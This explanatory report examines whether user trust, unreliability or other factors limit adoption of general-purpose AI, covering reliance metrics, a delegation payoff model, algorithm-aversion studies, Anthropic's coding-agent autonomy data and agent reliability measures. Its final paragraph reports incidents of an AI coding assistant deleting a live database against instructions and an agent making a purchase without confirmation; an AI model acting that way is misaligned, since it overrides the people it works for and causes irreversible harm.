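# User trust as a limit on the adoption of general-purpose AI

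## What trust, reliance and adoption mean

A general-purpose AI system is one that people use for many kinds of task and that was not designed for any single one. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) are a familiar example. Agents, which use the same models to carry out work in several steps, are another. Many researchers, companies and governments think that people's trust in these systems now limits how widely they are used more than the systems' capabilities do.

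Others disagree. Some think the systems still fail too often. Some think the systems aren't useful enough, because a tool saves little time if it fits badly into a working day or its output takes long to check. And some think users already trust the systems too much, so more trust would do harm. Part of this dispute is about words. Surveys measure stated trust, experiments measure reliance, and companies count adoption, and each of these can change without the others.

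### From trust to use

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea to machines and treats trust as an attitude. For AI, trust can mean the expectation central to both definitions, that a system will do what the user needs when a failure would harm the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick needs little trust because little is at stake.

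Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that expectation. Mayer and colleagues divided a person's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts).

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the user says about trusting it. Mayer and colleagues distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person weighs trust against the risk in the situation and acts only if trust is greater, so the same level of trust can lead someone to hand over a small job but not a large one. People also cooperate without trust, for instance when a manager would punish any betrayal. Conversely, Lee and See noted that operators may leave a machine they trust switched off because they lack the time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

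Trust and reliance are linked in practice, but not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated readiness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

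Adoption is use of a system, and researchers can measure it by whether people use the system, how often, and how much they hand over to it. A firm in which every employee opens a chatbot daily to tidy up emails scores high on the first two measures and low on the third. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much autonomy models can handle and how much users give them. Adoption has many causes besides trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists convenience, employers' mandates, the difficulty of switching and the lack of an alternative. In its survey of 934 people, those with higher trust scores used AI more often and for more purposes, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether trust led to use or the reverse.

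People can trust automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the resulting failures misuse (over-reliance on automation) and disuse (neglect of it), terms engineers still use. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which often occurred because designers had ignored how rare the real danger was. Lee and See collected cases of both failures. In two cases of misuse, pilots failed to take over as an autopilot flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In a case of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

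For AI advice, over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting, or never seeking, outputs that would have been right. (Psychologists call a general tendency to defer to machines automation bias, and a tendency to reject their advice algorithm aversion.)

Lee and See's remedy was to match trust to the machine, and they distinguished three aspects of that match. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a good system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. Matching trust to an AI system requires all three, because trust has to rise and fall with how often the system is right on the task at hand.

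### Trust in an output and trust in a company

Mayer and colleagues said the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "trust them to do what?" With AI, one also has to ask who "they" are, because a person may expect a chatbot's answer to be correct and also expect its maker to misuse the conversation. Lee and See cite an older workplace study that found a similar split. Trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether it seemed supportive and just.

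Lai and colleagues found the same distinction in 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a Chinese high school. Worries about privacy, copyright and accountability mostly concerned developers, platforms and regulators, while worries about accuracy concerned the answers. The two kinds of worry could overlap, however. One participant distrusted generative AI altogether because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission.

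Questionnaires have not settled how sharply most people distinguish trust in an AI system's competence from belief in its benevolence and integrity. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States and found that the two formed separate dimensions. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, the questions about integrity clustered with those about competence instead. A poll that asks only whether people "trust AI" therefore mixes at least two attitudes in unknown proportions. This matters because the remedies differ, and more accurate answers would not address someone's objection to where the data goes.

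### Measuring appropriate reliance

Stated trust cannot show whether people accept the right outputs, so experimenters observe what people do. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. Without the first answer, experimenters could not tell whether the AI persuaded the participant or the participant would have given the same final answer anyway.

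*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) derives two rates from the design. It excludes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, which leaves four outcomes.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
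| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The rate of rejecting right advice is the number of under-reliance cases divided by all cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The rate of following wrong advice is the number of over-reliance cases divided by all cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Both rates would be zero for a perfect user.

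In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the test items so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who began with the wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 29.59% of the time, and those who began with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 28.13% of the time. These similar rates suggest that participants were reluctant to switch and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. The researchers instead focused on the 71.87% of cases in which participants held out against wrong advice, which they took as a sign that people could recognise it.

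A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. Their rate of switching to right advice was higher than the first group's, at 38.87%, while their rate of switching to wrong advice, 30.55%, did not differ significantly. Stated trust was practically the same in both groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

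Simpler measures of reliance can also mislead, because they can rise whether people follow more good advice or more bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common ones: the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Even a combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points, but they made people somewhat more willing to follow advice and no better at spotting errors. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them.

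Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the scheme in the table and ten that used an older one, which also counts a person as over-relying if they start with a wrong answer, get the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it. The same behaviour can therefore produce different rates in different papers. A deeper problem is that the usual count depends on hindsight. Following a system that is right 99 times in 100 is sensible even on the one occasion when it is wrong, but that occasion is counted as over-reliance.

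Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, proposed judging reliance by expected payoff. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's first answer, and compare it with the level an ideal decision-maker would choose with the same information. They divide the payoff people lose into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

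They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original analysis attributed the lost performance to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Their main estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker would do is biased upward because it lets that decision-maker learn from the same answers it is tested on, but a stricter estimate led them to the same conclusion. If the finding holds more widely, helping people see which answers to trust would achieve much more than persuading them to trust AI more, or less, across the board.

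These experiments miss a form of under-reliance that matters for adoption, because every participant has to look at the AI's answer. In ordinary life, people may under-rely on AI most often by never asking it, and none of the rates in the table measure this. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks where they had no expertise and little at stake.

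### Why a general-purpose system is hard to judge

A calculator does one kind of thing and is always right within its range, so a few minutes' use justifies trusting it indefinitely. It is harder to judge when to trust an autopilot, as the A320 crash shows, but an autopilot also has a fixed job, and pilots can learn the modes in which it works and the conditions in which it does not. A chatbot has no fixed job. People can ask it to write a birthday poem, answer a tax question or find a fault in a spreadsheet, and a good poem is poor evidence that its tax answer will be right. Mayer and colleagues similarly argued that judgements of a person's ability may not carry over between dissimilar tasks. Applying Lee and See's functional specificity to a system with thousands of possible tasks would require thousands of separate judgements.

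The failures are also uneven. Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does it. An impressive answer is evidence mainly of capability. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn, from random ones, which don't. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever of the two, person or machine, is right more often. When errors are systematic, it is worth judging case by case, but only for a user who can see the pattern. The wording of a language model's answer gives little help with this because, as Lai and colleagues point out, fluent text can conceal uncertainty or unsupported claims.

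Users make rough distinctions about when to trust AI. One interviewee in that study worried little about the accuracy of AI-written fiction but was far more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts as they were for minor work but checked specialist answers against academic sources. To make finer distinctions, users need signals from outside the text. The system may show which documents support which statements (source attribution) or decline to answer when it lacks a reliable answer (abstention). Users may also go by the system's track record of successes and failures.

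### A simple model of delegation

Whether to hand over a task depends on more than the chance of success. Suppose a correct output is worth V to the user, and doing the task oneself yields S. An error that the user fails to notice costs L. Checking costs c, the time and effort of finding out whether the output is right, and catches every error; having caught one, the user does the task alone after all and still gets S. If the AI is right with probability p, the user has three options, with these average payoffs:

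- do the task alone: S
- use the AI and check: pV + (1 − p)S − c
- use the AI unchecked: pV − (1 − p)L

Checking beats working alone when pV + (1 − p)S − c > S. Subtracting S from both sides leaves p(V − S) > c, so the lower threshold is

p > c / (V − S).

Relying unchecked beats checking when pV − (1 − p)L > pV + (1 − p)S − c. The pV terms cancel, which leaves c > (1 − p)(S + L), and the upper threshold is

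p > 1 − c / (S + L).

If V = 10, S = 4, L = 40 and c = 2, the lower threshold is 2/6, or one third, and the upper threshold is 1 − 2/44, or about 95.5%. In the wide range between them, the best choice is to use the AI and check its work. A system that is wrong more often than right can therefore be worth using if checking takes little effort, while one that is right nine times in ten can still be too risky to use unchecked. If c rises above 5.28, checking is never the best choice, and a single threshold of (S + L)/(V + L), here 88%, separates working alone from relying on the AI unchecked.

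Users act on the probability they believe, but their payoff depends on the true probability. A user who believes the AI is right 30% of the time, when the truth is 97%, works alone and gets 4, because 30% is below one third. Relying on the AI unchecked would have given 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 8.5. A user who believes 97% when the truth is 80% relies on it unchecked and gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. Checking would have given this user 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 2 = 6.8, and even working alone would have given 4.

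Smaller misjudgments often lose the user much less. A user who thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, when it is right 97% of the time, will check its answers and get 7.82 instead of 8.5. A belief only has to fall in the right range to lead to the best choice, and the middle range, where users check, is wide when checking is easy.

Now suppose the AI's performance is uneven, and the 80% is an average over two equally common kinds of task. The AI is right 99% of the time on one kind and 61% of the time on the other. A user who knows only the average checks everything and gets 6.8. A user who can tell the tasks apart relies on the AI unchecked for the easy kind (9.5) and checks the hard kind (5.66), for an average of 7.58. The extra 0.78 comes from telling the tasks apart, with no change in the system or in anyone's overall level of trust.

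Distrust of the company enters the calculation differently, as a loss from any use of the AI, whether or not the user checks its answers. If handing over the data feels like a loss of 4, using the AI and checking is no longer worthwhile at any level of accuracy, and relying on it unchecked is worthwhile only above 96% accuracy.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the errors that real checks miss, users who cannot check at all, and people who may want more than a favourable average outcome because they fear a large loss. Accounting for any of these would change the thresholds, but the rival views would still depend on the distinction between what a user believes and what is true.

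### What would count as a bottleneck

To say that trust limits adoption is to compare trust with other factors. Use is worthwhile here if it leaves the user better off, on average, than doing the task alone. The bottleneck is the factor that would increase worthwhile use most if it were eased while the others stayed fixed. Each view of what limits AI corresponds to a different variable in the model, and each would be correct for some values. V, S, L and c keep their earlier values unless the table gives another.

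| View | Variable | Example | Payoff now | Payoff after easing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users trust too little | Belief, below the truth | Belief 30%, truth 97% | 4, working alone | 8.5, once belief matches truth |
| Systems are too unreliable | True reliability | Belief and truth both 30% | 4, working alone | 8.5, once both reach 97% |
| Checking takes too long | Checking cost | Belief and truth both 85%, c = 6 | 4, working alone | 7.1, once c falls to 2 |
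| The output is worth too little | Value of the task | Belief and truth both 95%, V = 5 | 4, working alone | 7.7, once V reaches 10 |
| Users trust too much | Belief, above the truth | Belief 97%, truth 80% | 0, relying unchecked | 6.8, once belief matches truth |

In the last case, the user is an adopter both before and after the correction. Usage figures would show neither the problem nor the improvement, so the test concerns worthwhile use rather than use in general.

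Applying the test to real people is harder than the table suggests, because the variables interact. Improving the unreliable system helps only if the user's belief rises too; a user whose belief stayed at 30% would keep working alone even if the system became perfect. Lowering the cost of checking can also increase use without increasing trust. The sceptic who believes 30% starts using the AI once checking costs less than 1.8, and at a cost of 1.5 gets 8.32, almost the full benefit, without changing their mind. The factors also have no natural common unit, so comparing the effects of easing them makes sense only for changes that take similar effort.

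Low trust among people who do not use AI is weak evidence that distrust stops them from using it, because the AI may in fact be unreliable on their tasks. Someone who believes a system is right 30% of the time would give a pollster the same answer whether or not that belief was correct. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to know how often the system would have been right on the tasks people kept for themselves.

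## The case that trust limits use

People who see trust as the main limit on AI use think that AI systems could now do many of the tasks people keep for themselves, and that the systems' capabilities have grown faster than people's willingness to use them. The argument is most persuasive for agents, which need permission to act on a person's behalf. An agent cannot sort an inbox until the owner lets it read the mail, or book a trip until someone lets it spend money. Someone who refuses these permissions will not use an agent for either task, however capable the model becomes.

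### Who makes the case

Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026) argues that agents "are here, and they work", and that the main barriers to adoption are now psychological. Its authors include Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and Thomas McKinlay, founder of the co-publisher Science Says. They asked leaders at companies with a combined total of more than 700,000 employees about the problems they were seeing, then searched behavioural research for remedies.

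The Blueprint divides the problem into three "frictions". Perceived competence is the user's belief that the agent can do the job, whatever its real ability. Trust is willingness to rely on the agent despite uncertainty, which includes believing that it will act in the user's interests. Delegation of control is willingness to let the agent act on the user's behalf. This report's definition of trust includes perceived competence. Delegation of control is partly separate from trust, because a person may be sure that an agent would answer an email well and still want to write the reply themselves.

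Puntoni argues that people find it hard to decide whether to give an agent sensitive files or let it make payments, even though using agents is no longer technically hard. Without such access, agents "struggle to unlock real value". He describes the problem as "less and less the technology, and more and more the psychology" in *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*, Wharton Human-AI Research's summary of a webinar on the Blueprint.

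The Blueprint's headline figures give only moderate support to the claim that trust limits use. Worries about control, such as being unable to audit what an agent did, made up only 26% of the weight in decisions to adopt AI. Giving users a sense of ownership, for instance by letting them name the agent, raised adoption by up to 20%. The Blueprint also draws on interviews with leaders at Google, ServiceNow, Zapier and Workato. These companies sell agents or tools for building them, and would benefit if customers' hesitation were the main obstacle.

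Some of the Blueprint's advice would help people trust the right outputs, such as telling users where the agent fails. Other advice would raise trust in an agent whether or not it is reliable, which could increase use without increasing worthwhile use. For example, the Blueprint recommends precise figures over rounded ones because people find precision more trustworthy, but extra decimal places don't make an unreliable agent's answer more likely to be right.

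Governments make a similar argument for AI assurance, which means testing AI systems and vouching for the results. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argues that independent checks let firms show that a system deserves trust, and that the resulting confidence leads to adoption and economic growth. In the *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), UK ministers called boosting trust "essential to encouraging and enabling AI adoption".

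The government's own evidence is less clear. In the same response, the barrier firms cite most often is a lack of identified uses (71%), while 60% cite limited skills. These figures come from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, which surveyed 3,500 businesses in early 2025 and included 100 follow-up interviews. Most businesses said that concerns about trust had not stopped or delayed their deployment of AI. Businesses that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, but often because they had little idea how it would work for them.

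Two details in the survey favour the trust view. Fewer businesses cited ethical concerns, but 80% of those that did rated them a significant barrier, a higher share than for any other barrier. Agents were also the least used type of AI in the survey, at 7%, so the results are weak evidence about the systems the Blueprint describes.

The public mentions trust more readily. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that 38% of survey respondents named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. In an experiment described in Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, 744 Americans read about advances in AI and 747 read about other advances in the same fields. Those who read about AI expressed much less trust. The comparison is imperfect because, for language, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to talk. Neither result shows what people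 do when they have a task to finish and an AI system available.

### How errors damage trust in machines

Research on algorithm aversion gives a reason to doubt that the gap between AI's capability and its use will close by itself as people gain experience with it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm at work makes people more or less willing to rely on it.

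In the first of their five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of data. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, one made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, one did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine their bonus, which paid a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

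The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task, and nearly twice as large on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. The 741 people who saw how both the model and the human forecaster performed were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, even though 83% of them saw the model do better. Among that 83%, the drop was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The drop also appeared when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

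Participants in the first study also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The actual rates in the last row follow from average earnings of $1.78 and $1.38 on ten predictions.

| What participants had seen | Estimated rate for the model | Estimated rate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster's results | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Only their own results | 47.6% | 27.2% |
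| Only the model's results | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| *Actual rate* | *17.8%* | *13.8%* |

Every group overestimated how well both they and the model would forecast. Seeing the model make errors brought participants' estimates of it closer to the truth, so in one sense their trust became better calibrated. But those who saw only the model's results still overestimated themselves, and now rated themselves above the model. People with more accurate beliefs about a machine can therefore make a worse choice if they still misjudge the alternative.

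Participants considered more than accuracy, however. People who had seen both forecasters still estimated a higher accuracy rate for the model on average, and across the studies most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human. A desire for control may be part of the reason. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

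Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice on average, against 30% for the human advice. People also favoured the algorithm when predicting a song's chart position (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

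The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had the control groups in the earlier studies, which either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. People may therefore start out fairly trusting and turn away from an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. But seeing mistakes is probably not the full explanation, because Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

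Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own judgment. Seventy US national security professionals were the most resistant. They gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of lay people who received the same advice from an algorithm.

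Even people who like algorithms may rely on them too little. In another of the team's experiments, participants moved their own estimates only 34% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, which was based on 314 people's guesses. The most accurate policy would have been to adopt the algorithm's estimate outright.

Language models differ from these algorithms in ways that could weaken the effect. The experimenters showed participants the true result after every forecast, whereas chatbot users may not notice mistakes. Aversion should then be strongest among users who check answers or already know the subject. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues also had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, while a chatbot user can correct one answer and keep the next.

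### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, outside the laboratory, experienced users give coding agents more freedom than newcomers do. Programmers can often find out quickly whether code works, so if seeing errors drove people away, experienced users should give the agents less freedom.

The study covers Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, and the interface through which other companies build on Claude. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

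Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic attributes the rise to a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

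Anthropic found something similar among the companies that build on Claude. People were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason may be that approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it.

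The best-known finding is that Claude Code's longest turns, the stretches it works without stopping, have grown longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic argues that growth driven purely by capability would have come in jumps, and that the existing models could therefore already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

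Two further comparisons support this argument. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded from all this evidence that there was a "significant deployment overhang". But it later put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so users were not avoiding the tool.

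### Is there a deployment overhang?

The rise in turn length came mainly from the longest turns. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so typical users were not handing over longer jobs. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

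In the company's defence, an influx of cautious newcomers could keep the median flat even if every existing user were growing bolder, and the longest turns show what the most ambitious users can get from the same models. Those turns are reasonable evidence that a few people have found it worthwhile to give the models more autonomy, but they don't show that someone whose request takes 45 seconds has a longer job worth handing over.

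Growing trust is not the only possible explanation for the smoothness of the rise. Anthropic improves the product daily, and steady improvement would also produce a smooth curve, as would users moving to a new model at different times. However, faster models and helper agents that work in parallel shorten turns, so people's willingness to let Claude work alone may have grown more than the figures indicate. Anthropic says it cannot separate these influences.

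Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to their taste, since everyone starts with manual approval. If so, both the manufacturer's caution and the user's were limiting autonomy. But finding a setting does not take hundreds of sessions, so the gradual rise fits growing trust better than late discovery.

A harder problem is that users with 750 sessions are not typical of newcomers. The data on automatic approval cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start, and people who were disappointed with Claude Code may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

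This matters for the comparison with algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues counted everyone who turned away from the model, while a chart of remaining users omits those who left. Some people may leave because they distrust the tool, which would mean that trust does limit use, but people also leave tools that don't help them. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time and ask those who left why.

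The comparison with METR's estimate is the weakest support for an overhang. The five hours are the time a person would need for the task, whereas the longest turns are timed by how long Claude runs, and Claude might finish a five-hour human task in 40 minutes. METR also tested models in idealised conditions where mistakes had no consequences. A 50% success rate is far below what most people would want before leaving an agent unsupervised, and in the delegation model above it would usually justify checking the agent's work. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them to suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

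The reasons work stops also complicate the case that trust limits use. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice of approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. More trust would not supply the missing information. It might still affect which jobs people attempt, but session records don't include jobs that users never gave Claude.

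Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it earns more when people hand more work to Claude. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. Outsiders cannot inspect the sessions, and Claude did much of the classifying, including judging whether staff members' tasks had succeeded. In the study's favour, Anthropic published the flat median, the decline after mid-January and most of the objections above, although none of these helps its case. Only Anthropic could have linked its users' sessions over time, so without its study there would probably be no such data.

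The results may not carry over to work outside software. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes an agent easier to trust and its mistakes easier to catch. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way, and that the effort of checking could slow the growth of trust in law or medicine. Among the companies building on Claude, software accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. This gap is equally consistent with greater distrust in other fields and with agents being less reliable or less useful there.

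Even the data from Anthropic's staff can be read two ways. Interventions fell while success on the hardest tasks doubled, which would also happen if people had trusted the agent about the right amount all along and gave it more freedom as it improved. An experiment could test which reading is right by giving new users the same model, with automatic approval from the start for some and manual approval for others, and comparing how much work each group finishes and how much damage it has to repair. If the group with automatic approval did better, caution was holding the other group back.

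## The case that unreliability limits use

If the new users with automatic approval did worse than those who approved each step, the second group's caution would look like good judgement. Some researchers see low use of AI in general as similarly sensible. They think people hold back because the systems fail too often. On this view, the remedy is to build better systems, and raising trust in the current ones would do harm.

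The delegation model illustrates how much harm misplaced trust can do. Suppose a user correctly believes that the AI is right 30% of the time, and so works alone for a payoff of 4. If an advertisement convinces this user that the AI is right 97% of the time, they rely on it unchecked and get 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 40 = −25. A milder campaign that raises the belief to 60% leads them to check everything, for a payoff of 3.8, slightly worse than working alone.

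In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University place this view in a broader account of how AI spreads in stages. Narayanan's slides on the essay list these stages as methods, such as language models; products, such as an AI code editor; early adoption; and adaptation, as people change what they do. He sees a "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

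Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). That category included both errors and the burden of checking answers. But people often use things that worry them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption", but it also reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. So if unreliability limits use, it probably does so mainly by limiting which tasks people delegate to AI.

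### How small errors add up

Many jobs people might give an agent consist of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability sⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would therefore finish a 20-step job 36% of the time, while one that gets 99% right would finish it 82% of the time. The first agent has about even odds of finishing a job of 13 steps, and the second has about even odds at 69 steps.

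With the earlier values in the delegation model, a 36% chance of success is barely above the lower threshold of one third. Using the agent and checking its work gives 4.15, compared with 4 for working alone. If the chance of success is 82%, using the agent with checking gives 6.9. Leaving the work unchecked makes sense only above 95.5%, so each step of a 20-step job has to succeed about 99.8% of the time. In medicine or finance, an unnoticed error may do far more harm. If the loss from an error is 400 instead of 40, the threshold for the whole job rises to 99.5%, and each step has to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

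The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they notice and repair their own mistakes. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but fixes four out of five errors does as well as one that errs on 1%. But current systems are weak at this. Bengio and colleagues list "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the tasks general-purpose AI still struggles with. The formula also underestimates success when errors cluster. If most mistakes come from misunderstanding the initial request, they fall on the same few jobs, and more of the other jobs succeed than the formula predicts.

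### Passing once and passing every time

A capable system can be unreliable even on a short task, because a language model may handle the same request differently each time. Most benchmarks run each task once and report the average success rate, which hides this variation. Some researchers instead run each task k times and count it as passed if at least one attempt succeeds (pass@k) or only if every attempt succeeds (pass^k). Pass@k is close to a measure of capability, and pass^k to a measure of reliability.

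Two imaginary agents, one steady and one erratic, both succeed on 60% of attempts. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of success each time it tries any task.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks passed at least once in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
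| Tasks passed in all five attempts | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Nobody could depend on an erratic agent for any task, even if it can do nearly everything at its best. A user could learn which tasks to give a less capable but steady agent.

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs and calculate (2p − 1)², then average the results across tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. The table gives the value over many runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average, because an agent can look steadier than it is over a few runs.

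### Testing agents for reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures the team adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be catastrophic. The measures fall under four headings.

| Heading | What the researchers did | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Similar outcomes, actions and costs on every run |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | A success rate that holds up |
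| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence that matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | Used a language model to look for broken rules | Few violations, and mild ones |

The overall score averages the scores for the first three headings. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. They also describe real incidents in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

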